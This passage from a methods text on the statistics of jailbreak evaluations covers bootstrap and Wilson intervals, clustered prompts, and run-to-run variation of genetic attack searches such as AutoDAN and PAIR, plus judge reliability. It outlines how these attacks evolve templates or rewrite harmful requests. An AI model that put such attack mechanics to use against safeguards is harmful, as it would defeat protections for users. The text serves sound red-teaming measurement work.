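These shares depend on the attack's design. When each prompt has its own search, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the interval contains nearly all the search noise. If a paper reports a bootstrap interval but not whether prompts shared templates, readers cannot tell whether this is true of its interval.

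Wang states a similar condition for random seeds. Prediction noise averages out over questions only if the seed acts on each question separately. That holds for seeds used to generate answers but not for training seeds, because a different training seed can change the answers to all the questions at once. A search that evolves shared templates is like a training seed in this respect.

The condition matters because the same paper offers a shortcut that assumes independent noise. An evaluator can measure how much the answers to each question vary and calculate the variation between repeats from that, instead of comparing the overall scores of a few repeats. In a simulation with 100 questions and five repeats, the variance of the usual estimate was about 500 times that of the shortcut's estimate. But with the invented variances, the shortcut would give a standard deviation between runs of about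 3.6 points, when the five rates have a standard deviation of 11.1.

### How far off the interval can be

The bootstrap interval from one run is too narrow to describe the search in general, even with judge A as the standard. The bootstrap standard error is about 4.7 points, while the standard error for that broader claim is 11.5. If run effects are normally distributed, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate in only about 58% of repeated evaluations. With 1,000 prompts instead of 100, coverage would fall to about 22%, because the interval would shrink around the rate of that one run.

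D'Oro and colleagues measured the same kind of failure in a simulation based on real evaluation data. Their subject was AI agents that operate phone apps, and there was no attack or judge model. The simulated benchmark had 15 apps with eight tasks each. Every task came in 27 configurations, which varied such things as the data in the app and its visual theme, and the agent attempted each configuration three times. They simulated 200 evaluations and counted how often each version of the bootstrap contained the true score:

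| What the bootstrap redrew | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and tasks | 95% |

The table shows how badly an interval can fail when its calculation holds fixed something that the claim treats as variable. Tasks correspond to prompts here, so the table doesn't show what happens when an evaluator redraws prompts but not runs. The size of the failure depends on how much the omitted level varies. In another simulation in the paper, where tasks differed much less from one another, redrawing only the attempts gave 60% coverage and redrawing everything gave 100%, so the second interval was wider than necessary.

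Adding runs as a level in the bootstrap doesn't help an evaluator who has only one, because every redraw returns the same run.

The interval also leaves out the judge's strictness. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, the "attack" only repeated unchanged requests many times. Its success rate was 100% when judged by a search for refusal phrases and 50% when judged by a language model with a scoring guide. When every prompt succeeds, every redraw gives 100%, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Even a method better suited to extreme rates would put the lower limit at about 93% for 50 requests, far above the language model's 50%.

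A significance test over prompts, like the interval, does not account for errors by the judge. Beyer and colleagues reexamined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark, using counts they estimated from a published chart. The automated judge rated o1's responses safe on 274 prompts (88%) and Claude's on 247 (79%), a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally safe. Human labelers rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's safe, which gave a p-value of 0.38. The automated judge had understated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5, so most of the "highly significant" difference came from the judge.

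Technical settings can also shift the results for all the prompts together. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to append to a request, on 100 prompts with several reasonable implementations that differed in the conversation template, the model's numerical precision, and the filter for unusable text. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Some of that range may be search noise, but an interval computed from a single implementation would not include any variation caused by these settings.

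A statement of scope is an easy fix for much of this. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), a study of how models that process images and text choose physical experiments, states that its intervals describe variation across the sampled groups of test items under one run configuration, not variation across model versions, random seeds or data sources. The equivalent statement for run 1 is that the interval covers the choice of prompts, with run 1's templates and judge A held fixed.

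### Keeping related rows together

The bootstrap treats the rows as independent draws, but a prompt that succeeds in one run tends to succeed in the others. Five verdicts on one prompt therefore carry less information than one verdict on each of five prompts. If the evaluator pools all 500 verdicts under judge A and resamples single rows, the mean is 44%, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval is about 40 to 48%. This interval is too narrow, even if the claim is only about these five sets of templates.

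The remedy is to redraw whole prompts, keeping all five verdicts for each prompt drawn. The simplest way is to average each prompt's five verdicts, which restores the table to one row per prompt, and then follow the same procedure. With the invented variances, the standard error rises to 3.5 points and the interval widens to about 37 to 51%. This interval still treats the five sets of templates as fixed. For the search in general, the planning formula gave a standard error of 5.9 points.

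*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples whole clusters, or groups of related rows, rather than single rows. For some of its results, the verdicts on individual responses were lost, leaving only the overall rate for 670 responses to 52 prompts. The paper computed those intervals as if there had been only 52 responses, which makes them roughly three and a half times as wide as if all 670 were treated as independent. This is probably too cautious, since repeated responses to a prompt add some information, but it is better to overstate the uncertainty than to understate it.

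Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data*, gives a formula for the cost of clustering. If each cluster has $B$ rows and the correlation between rows in the same cluster is $\rho$, the variance of the mean grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+\rho(B-1)$$

In the invented data $\rho$ is about 0.4 and $B$ is 5, so the variance grows by a factor of about 2.6 and the interval's width by about 1.6. The 500 verdicts therefore give about as much precision as 200 independent ones. Clustering would not widen the interval if $\rho$ were 0, and the extra attempts on each prompt would add no information if it were 1.

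A test set may also contain related prompts, such as the same request in several languages or several wordings of one idea. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in common jailbreak datasets as highly repetitive. One dataset, HarmfulQA, has 20 prompts that begin by asking how to use cultural studies and differ in the harmful purpose that follows. If the target model's response depends mostly on the shared wording, those 20 prompts are closer to one independent prompt than to 20.

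Miller measured how much such grouping matters on three ordinary benchmarks with real model results:

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Standard error ignoring clusters | Standard error with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The correction tripled the standard error on DROP and hardly changed it on RACE-H, though both test reading comprehension. Since the size of the effect is hard to predict, an evaluator should group related prompts before looking at the verdicts, then resample whole groups. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which tests automated checks of scientific code, resamples whole problems to compute the interval for every rate. It also reports some intervals that ignore the grouping and marks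 them as too narrow.

Harm categories usually need to stay fixed across redraws. Maple and colleagues chose their 11 hazards deliberately, and another edition of the benchmark would presumably cover much the same ones. Redrawing whole hazards would produce test sets that nobody would build, with three copies of one hazard and none of another. D'Oro and colleagues kept all 15 of their apps in every redraw, redrew only within apps, and gave each app equal weight. An evaluator can do the same with prompts within hazards.

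After drawing a prompt, the evaluator could also redraw that prompt's attempts, which is called the hierarchical bootstrap. This tends to make the interval wider than necessary when each cluster is small, because the noise in a prompt's attempts already contributes to the differences between prompt averages, and redrawing the attempts partly counts it twice. In Anglin's simulations of texts grouped by author, redrawing whole authors worked well at about three texts per author, with a small correction described below. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, intervals from redrawing whole authors covered the true value only 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. An evaluation with 100 prompts and five attempts each is closer to the three-text case, so redrawing whole prompts should be enough.

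Ignoring the clusters was far worse than either choice. With about 30 texts per author, an interval that treated all the texts as independent covered the true value only about 65% of the time.

### Small test sets and rates near 0 or 100%

Beyer and colleagues found that common jailbreak datasets mostly contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that papers often use only part of them, sometimes as few as 40 or 50. They calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give an interval from 41.7 to 58.3%, even for a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt. A test of this size could therefore distinguish two defences only if they differed by a good deal. They also acknowledge that small sets can be justified, because attacks are expensive to run and 50 prompts can be enough to show a large effect.

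On small sets, the bootstrap interval is also somewhat too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual standard error formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short, and both did worse on smaller sets. Miller's advice assumed a large number of questions, so it doesn't really conflict with this warning, but many attack evaluations are too small for that assumption.

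The shortfall is worst when the true success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a well-defended model has a true success rate of 5%, about 36% of 20-prompt test sets will contain no successes. Every redraw of an all-zero table gives 0%, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. Anglin simulated the symmetric case, a true rate of 95% with a sample of 20, and found that the bootstrap and the usual formula both covered the true rate only 66% of the time. With a sample of 10, coverage was about 40%.

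Two other intervals avoid this collapse. The usual formula fails because it calculates the standard error from the measured rate, which is zero when nothing succeeds. The Wilson interval instead contains every possible true rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for the two ends, with $z=1.96$, gives

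$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5%. If none of $n$ prompts succeeds, that condition is $(1-p)^n=0.025$, so the upper limit is

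$$p=1-0.025^{1/n}$$

For 100 prompts, this is 3.6%, so a result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of one in 30.

The table compares the methods on some invented results:

| Harmful verdicts | Bootstrap | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 21–39% | 21.9–39.6% | 21.2–40.0% |
| 58 of 100 | 48–68% | 48.2–67.2% | 47.7–67.8% |
| 2 of 100 | 0–5% | 0.6–7.0% | 0.2–7.0% |
| 0 of 100 | 0–0% | 0–3.7% | 0–3.6% |
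| 38 of 40 | 87.5–100% | 83.5–98.6% | 83.1–99.4% |

For runs 1 and 4, the choice of method moves the interval's endpoints by at most one point, which is trivial compared with the 28-point difference between the runs. The choice matters in the last three rows, where the bootstrap makes the attack look more consistently weak or strong than the data support.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a simple Bayesian one, over the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. Anglin finds all the standard alternatives reasonable. The exact interval suits a safety claim of "no successes", where an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow. In the Python library SciPy, `binomtest(30, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives the Wilson interval, and `method="exact"` gives the exact one.

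Both formulas require independent yes-or-no verdicts. For clustered data, Anglin replaces $n$ in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size. With about 200 effective verdicts and a mean of 44%, this gives an interval of 37 to 51% for the pooled invented runs, the same interval as redrawing whole prompts gives. When there are few clusters, the effective sample size must be reduced further to allow for uncertainty in the variance estimate, but with 100 prompts this makes almost no difference.

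If an evaluator needs the bootstrap for a more complicated rate, Anglin suggests adding one invented success and one invented failure to the table before resampling, so that an all-zero table no longer gives a zero-width interval. For clustered data, the two extra verdicts form one additional cluster. Adding one of each brought coverage to about 95% or more for single proportions across the tested sample sizes, but adding two of each sometimes overcorrected badly when the sample was small and the rate extreme.

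These corrections still account only for the choice of prompts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), an evaluation of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports the exact upper limit of 3.6% where none of 100 prompts succeeded, and checks variation between seeds with a separate rerun. The distinction is especially important for a genetic search that shares templates across prompts, because all 100 prompts fail together if the search gets stuck and finds no working template. The 3.6% limit then applies only to that run's templates, and the next run could still succeed on half the prompts.

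## Measuring how much a genetic attack search varies from run to run

An evaluator has to run the search again to find out how much its results might differ. The likely difference depends on where the search uses random numbers and on how many prompts each random draw affects.

### How a genetic search works and where chance enters

Genetic attacks differ in detail but have the same main parts. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) describes a typical one, which evolves a single string of text that an attacker can add to any harmful request. The table lists the parts of this search and the random choices made in each.

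| Part | What the search does | What chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | Creates 10, 20 or 30 candidate texts | The whole content of each text |
| Fitness score | Measures how closely the target model's responses resemble compliance | Which 50 training requests each candidate faces, and any sampling by the target model |
| Selection | Compares two candidates and makes the fitter one a parent | Which candidates meet |
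| Recombination | Joins parts of two parents | Where to cut the parents |
| Mutation | Replaces small pieces of a text | Which pieces change, and to what |
| Stopping rule | Ends after 100 generations | Nothing, because the number is fixed |

Some other searches stop when their scores level off, so chance also affects how long a run lasts. Some compute the fitness score with a judge model, whose inconsistency then affects the search.

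Early luck affects the rest of a run because each generation descends from the one before. In a population of 20, the fittest candidate wins every comparison it enters and fills two of the 20 parent positions on average. Its descendants' share therefore roughly doubles each generation while they are rare, and they can dominate the population within about six generations. Lapid and colleagues also copy the best fifth of each population unchanged into the next. The remaining generations mostly refine the dominant kind of text, and only a rare mutation produces something quite different.

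The early leader may also not be the best candidate. The search scores each candidate on its own random sample of requests, so a candidate that gets easier requests will tend to score too high. If the fitness score were just a success rate, a candidate with a true rate of 50% would have a standard error of 7 percentage points on 50 requests, which is enough to reorder many candidates.

### One search for each prompt or one for all

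When each prompt has its own search, a lucky search on one prompt doesn't help the others. Suppose that the search for prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $q_i$, independently of the other searches. With the same $N$ prompts in every run, the standard deviation of the overall success rate between runs is

$$\mathrm{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(1-q_i)}\;\le\;\frac{0.5}{\sqrt N}$$

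The limit is 5 percentage points for 100 prompts. The actual value is lower if some prompts nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate searches against Vicuna give a rough idea of how much the overall success rate varies from run to run. Their success rate was 74%, and the correlation between runs was 0.62, so about 38% of the variance in individual outcomes is due to chance. These figures correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.7 points in the overall rate.

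*Depth, Not Breadth* gives a similar example from a non-genetic attack that makes 100 separate attempts on each of 100 prompts. Two repeats of one condition broke 61 and 59 prompts. A condition with fewer successes varied more in relative terms, breaking 15 prompts in one round of data collection and 8 in another.

This limit does not apply when a run evolves one text or one set of templates for all the prompts, because a lucky run can raise every $q_i$ at once. In the running example, the standard deviation is 11 points, more than twice the limit for separate searches.

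Separate searches that share a starting population fall between these cases. If each run generates a new population and uses it for all the prompts, a good or bad start affects the whole success rate, although the later random choices still average out. If every run uses the same population, you can't tell from the repeats how another population would have performed. AutoDAN, a widely used genetic attack, evolves hand-written jailbreak templates, so an evaluator who keeps the same templates in every run should describe them as part of the attack's settings.

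### Repeating the search

1. Fix the prompts, target model version, judge, population size, number of generations and all other settings before the first run. Do any tuning beforehand, in runs that don't count.
2. Choose the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who stops after a good run will overstate the average.
3. Start each run from nothing, with new random numbers for every part of the search. This includes the starting population unless it is one of the fixed settings.
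4. Keep every completed run, including those in which the search got stuck. Rerun only those that failed for technical reasons, and report how many there were.
5. Apply the same judge to every run's final responses.
6. List the success rate of every run, then give the mean, the standard deviation and the range.

Repeating a genetic search is difficult because each run takes so many queries. With a population of 20, one search by Lapid and colleagues takes 100,000 queries to the target model (100 generations × 20 candidates × 50 requests), so five runs would take 500,000. Halving the number of generations would allow twice as many runs with the same number of queries, but each search would be a weaker attack, and its results might vary more or less from run to run than those of the full search.

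For the running example, the report would list 30, 52, 41, 58 and 39%, with a mean of 44%, a standard deviation of 11 points and a range of 30 to 58%. The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean. The uncertainty of the mean itself is smaller, and a t interval expresses it. For $S$ runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar x \pm t_{S-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt S}$$

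The multiplier $t_{S-1}$ replaces the usual 1.96 and is larger when there are few runs, because a standard deviation estimated from a few runs is itself unreliable. It is 2.78 for five runs, which gives 44 ± 13.7, or about 30 to 58%. (That this matches the range of the five runs is a coincidence.)

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy import stats
rates = np.array([30, 52, 41, 58, 39])
s = rates.std(ddof=1)
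half = stats.t.ppf(0.975, len(rates) - 1) * s / np.sqrt(len(rates))
print(rates.mean(), s, half)
```

Without `ddof=1`, NumPy divides by the number of runs instead of the number of runs minus one, which gives a standard deviation of 9.9.

This interval covers the choice of random numbers, with the 100 prompts, the settings and judge A held fixed.

### Why a bootstrap over a few runs is too narrow

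An evaluator who already has code for bootstrapping over prompts might apply it to the five run rates. This gives an interval of about 36% to 53%, which is less than two-thirds as wide as the t interval.

A bootstrap over five runs gives too narrow an interval for two reasons. Resampling treats the five observed rates as if they were the whole population of runs, which shrinks the standard error by about 11%, the same effect as leaving out `ddof=1`. The bootstrap also ignores uncertainty in the standard deviation, which the t interval accounts for with a larger multiplier. Both problems disappear in large samples, so the bootstrap works well over 100 prompts but badly over five runs. If run rates are normally distributed, the nominal 95% interval from five runs contains the true mean roughly 85% of the time.

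With three runs, the 95% percentile interval extends from the lowest run to the highest. This is because a resample contains only the lowest run with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, and the same is true for the highest run. The interval misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. If a run is equally likely to fall on either side, that happens a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval covers the mean 75% of the time.

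The t interval assumes that run rates roughly follow a bell curve. A search that usually reaches about 55% but sometimes gets stuck near zero violates this assumption, and five runs are too few to check whether the assumption holds. This is another reason to list every run.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. The table assumes an observed standard deviation of 11 points, as in the example. Its last column is for a search that gets stuck in one run out of five.

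| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Chance of never seeing a stuck run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 27 points | 6 to 69 points | 51% |
| 5 | ± 14 points | 7 to 32 points | 33% |
| 10 | ± 8 points | 8 to 20 points | 11% |
| 20 | ± 5 points | 8 to 16 points | 1% |

Three runs can reveal that a search is very unstable, but similar results across all three are poor evidence of stability. Five runs give a usable interval for the mean if a wide interval is acceptable. Going from five to ten narrows the interval by over 40%, so ten is a sensible target when the search uses shared templates and the budget allows it. Separate searches need fewer repeats to estimate the overall rate precisely, because the limit of $0.5/\sqrt N$ rules out large variation.

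Watching the running average settle is a less reliable guide. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, a study of attacks on an AI agent, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) added their five seeds one at a time and found that the average seemed to settle after three or four. They warn that this rests on one ordering of the seeds. Their results in one configuration were 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2, so the running averages were 16, 8, 5.7, 5.3 and 4.6. In reverse order, they would have been 2, 3, 2.3, 1.8 and 4.6. Stopping after four seeds would have given an average of about 5 in the original order and about 2 in reverse.

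### What published repeats show

Bhatt and colleagues' study is the clearest demonstration of large variation between seeds, although its search is not genetic. They adapted Go-Explore to attack an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, with access to simulated files, email and other tools. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They compared two rules for when two situations count as the same. One is based only on the names of the tools that the agent used, and the other also includes details such as the user's messages. Each run lasted 90 seconds, and the table gives the number of findings.

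| Rule | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Full details | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 | 6.5 |

(The paper gives 6.0 for the last standard deviation, but the listed counts give 6.5.)

On seed 42, the detailed rule looks eight times as good as the other rule. Both rules average 1.75 findings across the remaining seeds, so the apparent advantage comes entirely from that one run.

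The same seed affects another of the paper's conclusions. Bhatt and colleagues report that rewarding the search for certain behaviours reduced findings by 94%, from 16 to 1. They made that comparison only with seed 42, and the 16 is the highest count in the table. The other four seeds gave 0 to 4 findings without rewards, so a result of 1 with rewards would have been unremarkable.

These numbers don't translate directly into attack success rates, because a finding is an alert from an automatic detector and 70 to 90% of the alerts were false positives. The target model also ran at temperature 0.7, so the variation includes its sampling. In another experiment, three agents that started from the same seed made 7, 0 and 0 findings, so fixing the seed of the search did not make the results repeatable.

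At the other extreme, *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras et al., 2025) reports almost no variation. It tested several attacks, including AutoDAN, on 159 prompts and 13 target models, using three random seeds. AutoDAN's success rate had a standard deviation of zero for ten of the targets and 0.3 points for the other three. Changing one verdict out of 159 in one of the three repeats would produce a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

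Mura and colleagues present the small spread as a sign that their judge is consistent, which suggests that they repeated the scoring, and perhaps regenerated the responses, without repeating the search. The spread is therefore probably not evidence that a genetic search is stable. AutoDAN succeeded on about 89% of prompts against Vicuna. If new searches were independent across prompts and as variable as Alotaibi and Ahmed's, the standard deviation of that success rate would be about 1.5 points, five times the reported value.

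Lapid and colleagues provide indirect evidence on searches that evolve one text for all prompts. They tried 27 combinations of settings against Vicuna and got success rates from 90.7 to 98.4%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. That spread includes the effects of both the settings and chance in the search, so chance alone can't have contributed much. However, each rate is an average over two random splits of the data into training and test requests, which hides some variation. Rates so close to 100% also had little room to vary, and the success rule was lenient, requiring only that the response begin with a set phrase of agreement and contain no listed refusal phrase. Still, the results show that a shared text doesn't always lead to swings as large as those in the running example.

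In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose templates that compress a multi-turn conversation into a single message, and kept the more successful templates over five generations. Against GPT-4.1, 103 of 230 trials succeeded, a rate of 44.8% with a Wilson interval of 38.5 to 51.2%. Readers can easily mistake this interval over scored cases for one over searches.

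The paper reports one five-generation search with a fixed seed. The language model that proposed templates ran at temperature 0.7, so another search would probably have produced different ones, and the paper's interval doesn't include that variation. The interval also pools evolved templates with hand-written ones. Three hand-written starting templates account for 150 of the 230 trials and succeeded in 69 of them (46%). The two evolved templates succeeded in 34 of 80 (42.5%), with a Wilson interval of about 32 to 53%. Evolution therefore brought no visible improvement on this target, but one search can't show whether that result is typical.

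Alotaibi and Ahmed's study is the only one of these genetic and evolutionary studies that clearly repeats the complete search at unchanged settings and reports how the runs compare. It didn't use shared templates. The 11 points in the running example are invented, so an evaluator shouldn't use them as a default for a real attack.

### The average run, the best run and success within a budget

Once there are several runs, an evaluator can summarize them in three ways that readers easily confuse.

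| Quantity | Attacker it describes | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Average run | Runs the search once | 44% |
| Best of five runs | Runs it five times and keeps the most successful templates | 58% |
| At least one success in five runs | Tries the templates from all five runs on every request | Between 58 and 100% |

The five run rates aren't enough to calculate the share of prompts that at least one run broke. If the weaker runs succeeded only on prompts that run 4 also broke, the share is 58%, but if the runs broke different prompts, it could reach 100%. To calculate it, the evaluator needs each run's verdict on each prompt.

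#### At least one success

Suppose an evaluator has recorded $m$ independent attempts on each prompt and wants the success rate for an attacker with a budget of $b$ attempts, where $b$ is at most $m$. If prompt $i$ succeeded in $c_i$ attempts, the estimate is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{b}}{\binom{m}{b}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all sets of $b$ recorded attempts that contain no success. Each set of $b$ recorded attempts is a fair sample of $b$ new attempts, so this share is an unbiased estimate of the probability that $b$ new attempts all fail. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses this estimator for its attack success rates.

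For a prompt that succeeded in two of five runs, the estimated success rate with a budget of two runs is $1-\binom{3}{2}/\binom{5}{2}=1-3/10$, or 70%. The formula $1-(1-p)^b$, with the observed rate of 40% as $p$, gives 64%. This formula's estimate is too low on average because it includes cases where the attacker draws the same recorded run twice.

Using the average success rate over all prompts makes the opposite error. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested a defence called SAGE, which has the target model assess each request before answering. On Gemma 2, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. If every prompt had a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts per prompt would break about 18 of the 100 prompts. Only 12 broke, because the successes clustered on some prompts. A separate classifier stopped fewer individual attempts (95.6%), but attacks broke only 10 prompts against it. The ranking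 of the two defences therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts attempts or prompts.

Rankings of attacks can also change with the budget. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate at 15 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led one based on fictional scenarios by 32 points when the rewriting attack had five searches and the fictional attack had one response. When the rewriting attack had one search and the fictional attack had five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

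The estimator can't go beyond the recorded number of attempts. Feng and colleagues extrapolate by assuming that the prompts' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If its two parameters are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the success rate within a large budget is approximately

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,b^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts almost never succeed, so the rate rises slowly with more attempts. From 100 attempts per prompt, a version of this method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Their model treats each attempt as a fresh pass through attacker, target and judge. For a genetic attack, that means a complete new search.

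The thousands of candidates in one genetic search aren't independent attempts, because each generation builds on the last. *Cortex* therefore counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial. An evaluator can count either complete runs or repeated responses to one finished attack text as attempts, but should say which. Counting repeated responses measures variation from the target model's sampling but leaves out variation between searches.

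Repeated responses to the same prompt may not be separate attempts. At first, one attack in *Depth, Not Breadth* sent an identical text 100 times to a target at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The responses differed only through small numerical effects in the system, so they amounted to one attempt copied 100 times. After finding this, the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the experiments. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each prompt by the number of attempts. The median of that ratio should be close to 1, although a defence that always returns the same refusal also lowers it.

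#### The best of several runs

The best run's success rate depends on the number of runs as well as on the attack. If success rates across runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 44% and a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of three runs averages about 53%, the best of five 57% and the best of twenty 65%. Readers therefore can't interpret a paper's best result unless it also reports the number of runs.

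The best run's score is also partly due to luck on these particular prompts. With the invented variances, about a tenth of the variance between runs comes from noise that another test of the same templates wouldn't reproduce, so we would expect run 4's templates to score about 57% on a second test instead of 58%. The drop is small here but would be larger with fewer prompts. To avoid this problem, evaluators can choose the templates on one set of prompts and measure them on another, as Lapid and colleagues did with their training and test requests.

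It is harder to put an interval around the best result than around the mean. Earlier work in machine learning recommended the bootstrap for this. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues replaced the resampling with an exact formula for the expected best score. The formula removed the random noise of resampling but still treats the observed scores as the whole population. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues proved that this estimate is too low on average.

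For example, a resample of the five runs leaves out run 4 about a third of the time, and its maximum is then at most 52%. No resample can exceed 58%, although a new set of five runs easily could. The average maximum over all resamples is 55.2%, below the 58% that the five runs reached.

Tang and colleagues give an unbiased alternative that averages the maximum over all sets of $b$ different runs. In the example, the maxima of the ten possible pairs of runs average 50.9%. Resampling with replacement gives a lower figure, 49.5%, because it sometimes pairs a run with itself. For yes-or-no outcomes, the unbiased version is the formula for the probability of at least one success.

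The bootstrap interval performs worse than the bootstrap estimate. For the best of five runs, it extends from 41 to 58%. Its upper end is always the best observed run's rate, so it can contain the true expected maximum only if that rate is at least as high. If run rates are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval of this kind covers the true value less than half the time.

More data makes the bootstrap more reliable, but even 50 scores may still be too few. Tang and colleagues simulated samples of that size, based on real results from tuning neural networks to classify text. The bootstrap's 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 tries contained the true value only about 70% of the time. An evaluator with only a few runs should list their results and give no interval for the maximum.

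### Seeds and settings

Run-to-run variation is the spread in results when the same attack is repeated with different random seeds. Changing a setting changes the attack itself, so an evaluator should report the spread across settings separately.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on its settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 configurations of an attack that teaches the target model, Mistral 7B, a secret code. The best configuration succeeded on 81% of 100 prompts and the average was 16%, but for every prompt at least one configuration succeeded. They also tested nine configurations of PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request, on the same target. The best succeeded on 69% of prompts and the average was 40%. When they took the best configuration for each of PAIR's three instruction templates,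 at least one of the three succeeded on 88% of prompts.

They argue that papers should publish all three figures, along with a measure of how far the best result exceeds the average:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{average rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

This "variant sensitivity measure" was 0.80 for the code attack and 0.43 for PAIR on Mistral. On the smaller model Qwen3 0.6B it was 0.31 for PAIR.

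The study reports no repeated seeds, so the differences between its configurations may be partly due to chance. The five runs in the running example use identical settings, but treating them as five configurations would give a VSM of (58 − 44)/58, or 0.24, from chance alone. Chance can't plausibly explain the whole gap in the code attack, where many configurations scored exactly 0% and others 80%. For PAIR, a value of 0.31 or 0.43 is harder to interpret without knowing how much one configuration varies when repeated. The number of rewriting rounds clearly had an effect, since success rose with each added round for every template, but the differences between templates are less certain.

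The same problem affects the claim that PAIR's three templates succeed on different prompts. After three rounds on Mistral, the templates succeeded on 53, 55 and 69% of prompts, and at least one template succeeded on 88%. But three attempts with a single template would also succeed on more prompts than one attempt. If every prompt were equally vulnerable and the three attempts were independent, these rates would give a combined 93%, slightly more than the observed figure. Comparing the 88% with the combined success rate of three runs of the best template would show how much using different templates adds.

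Another limitation is that the average over configurations depends on which ones the researchers included. Adding ineffective settings lowers the average and raises the VSM without changing the attack. The average over seeds doesn't have this problem, since the random number generator determines how often each kind of run occurs.

Trying many settings once each and reporting the best result brings back the best-of-several bias. If nine settings all had a true average of 44% and a standard deviation between runs of 11 points, the highest score would be about 60% on average. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing a setting, repeating it with new seeds, and reporting only the new runs.

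## Measuring how much the result depends on the judge

An evaluator doesn't have to run the attack again to find out how much the judge matters, because all the measurements use responses that are already stored. There are three things to measure:

| Quantity | What the evaluator does with the stored responses | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-call variation | Sends them to the same judge again | The share of verdicts that change |
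| Between-judge variation | Sends all of them to several judges | One success rate for each judge |
| Judge error | Has people label a random sample | The rates of missed harms and false alarms |

A good result on one of these doesn't imply a good result on the others. For example, a judge that labels every response harmless gives the same label every time it is called, but it misses every harmful response.

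### Scoring the same responses again

To measure repeat-call variation, the evaluator sends the stored responses to the same judge a second time, with the same instructions and settings, and counts the verdicts that change. Suppose the judge labels response $i$ harmful with probability $q_i$. Two calls then differ with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$, which is twice the variance of a single verdict. If a share $d$ of the $n$ verdicts changes, the standard deviation of the success rate between passes is therefore about

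$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

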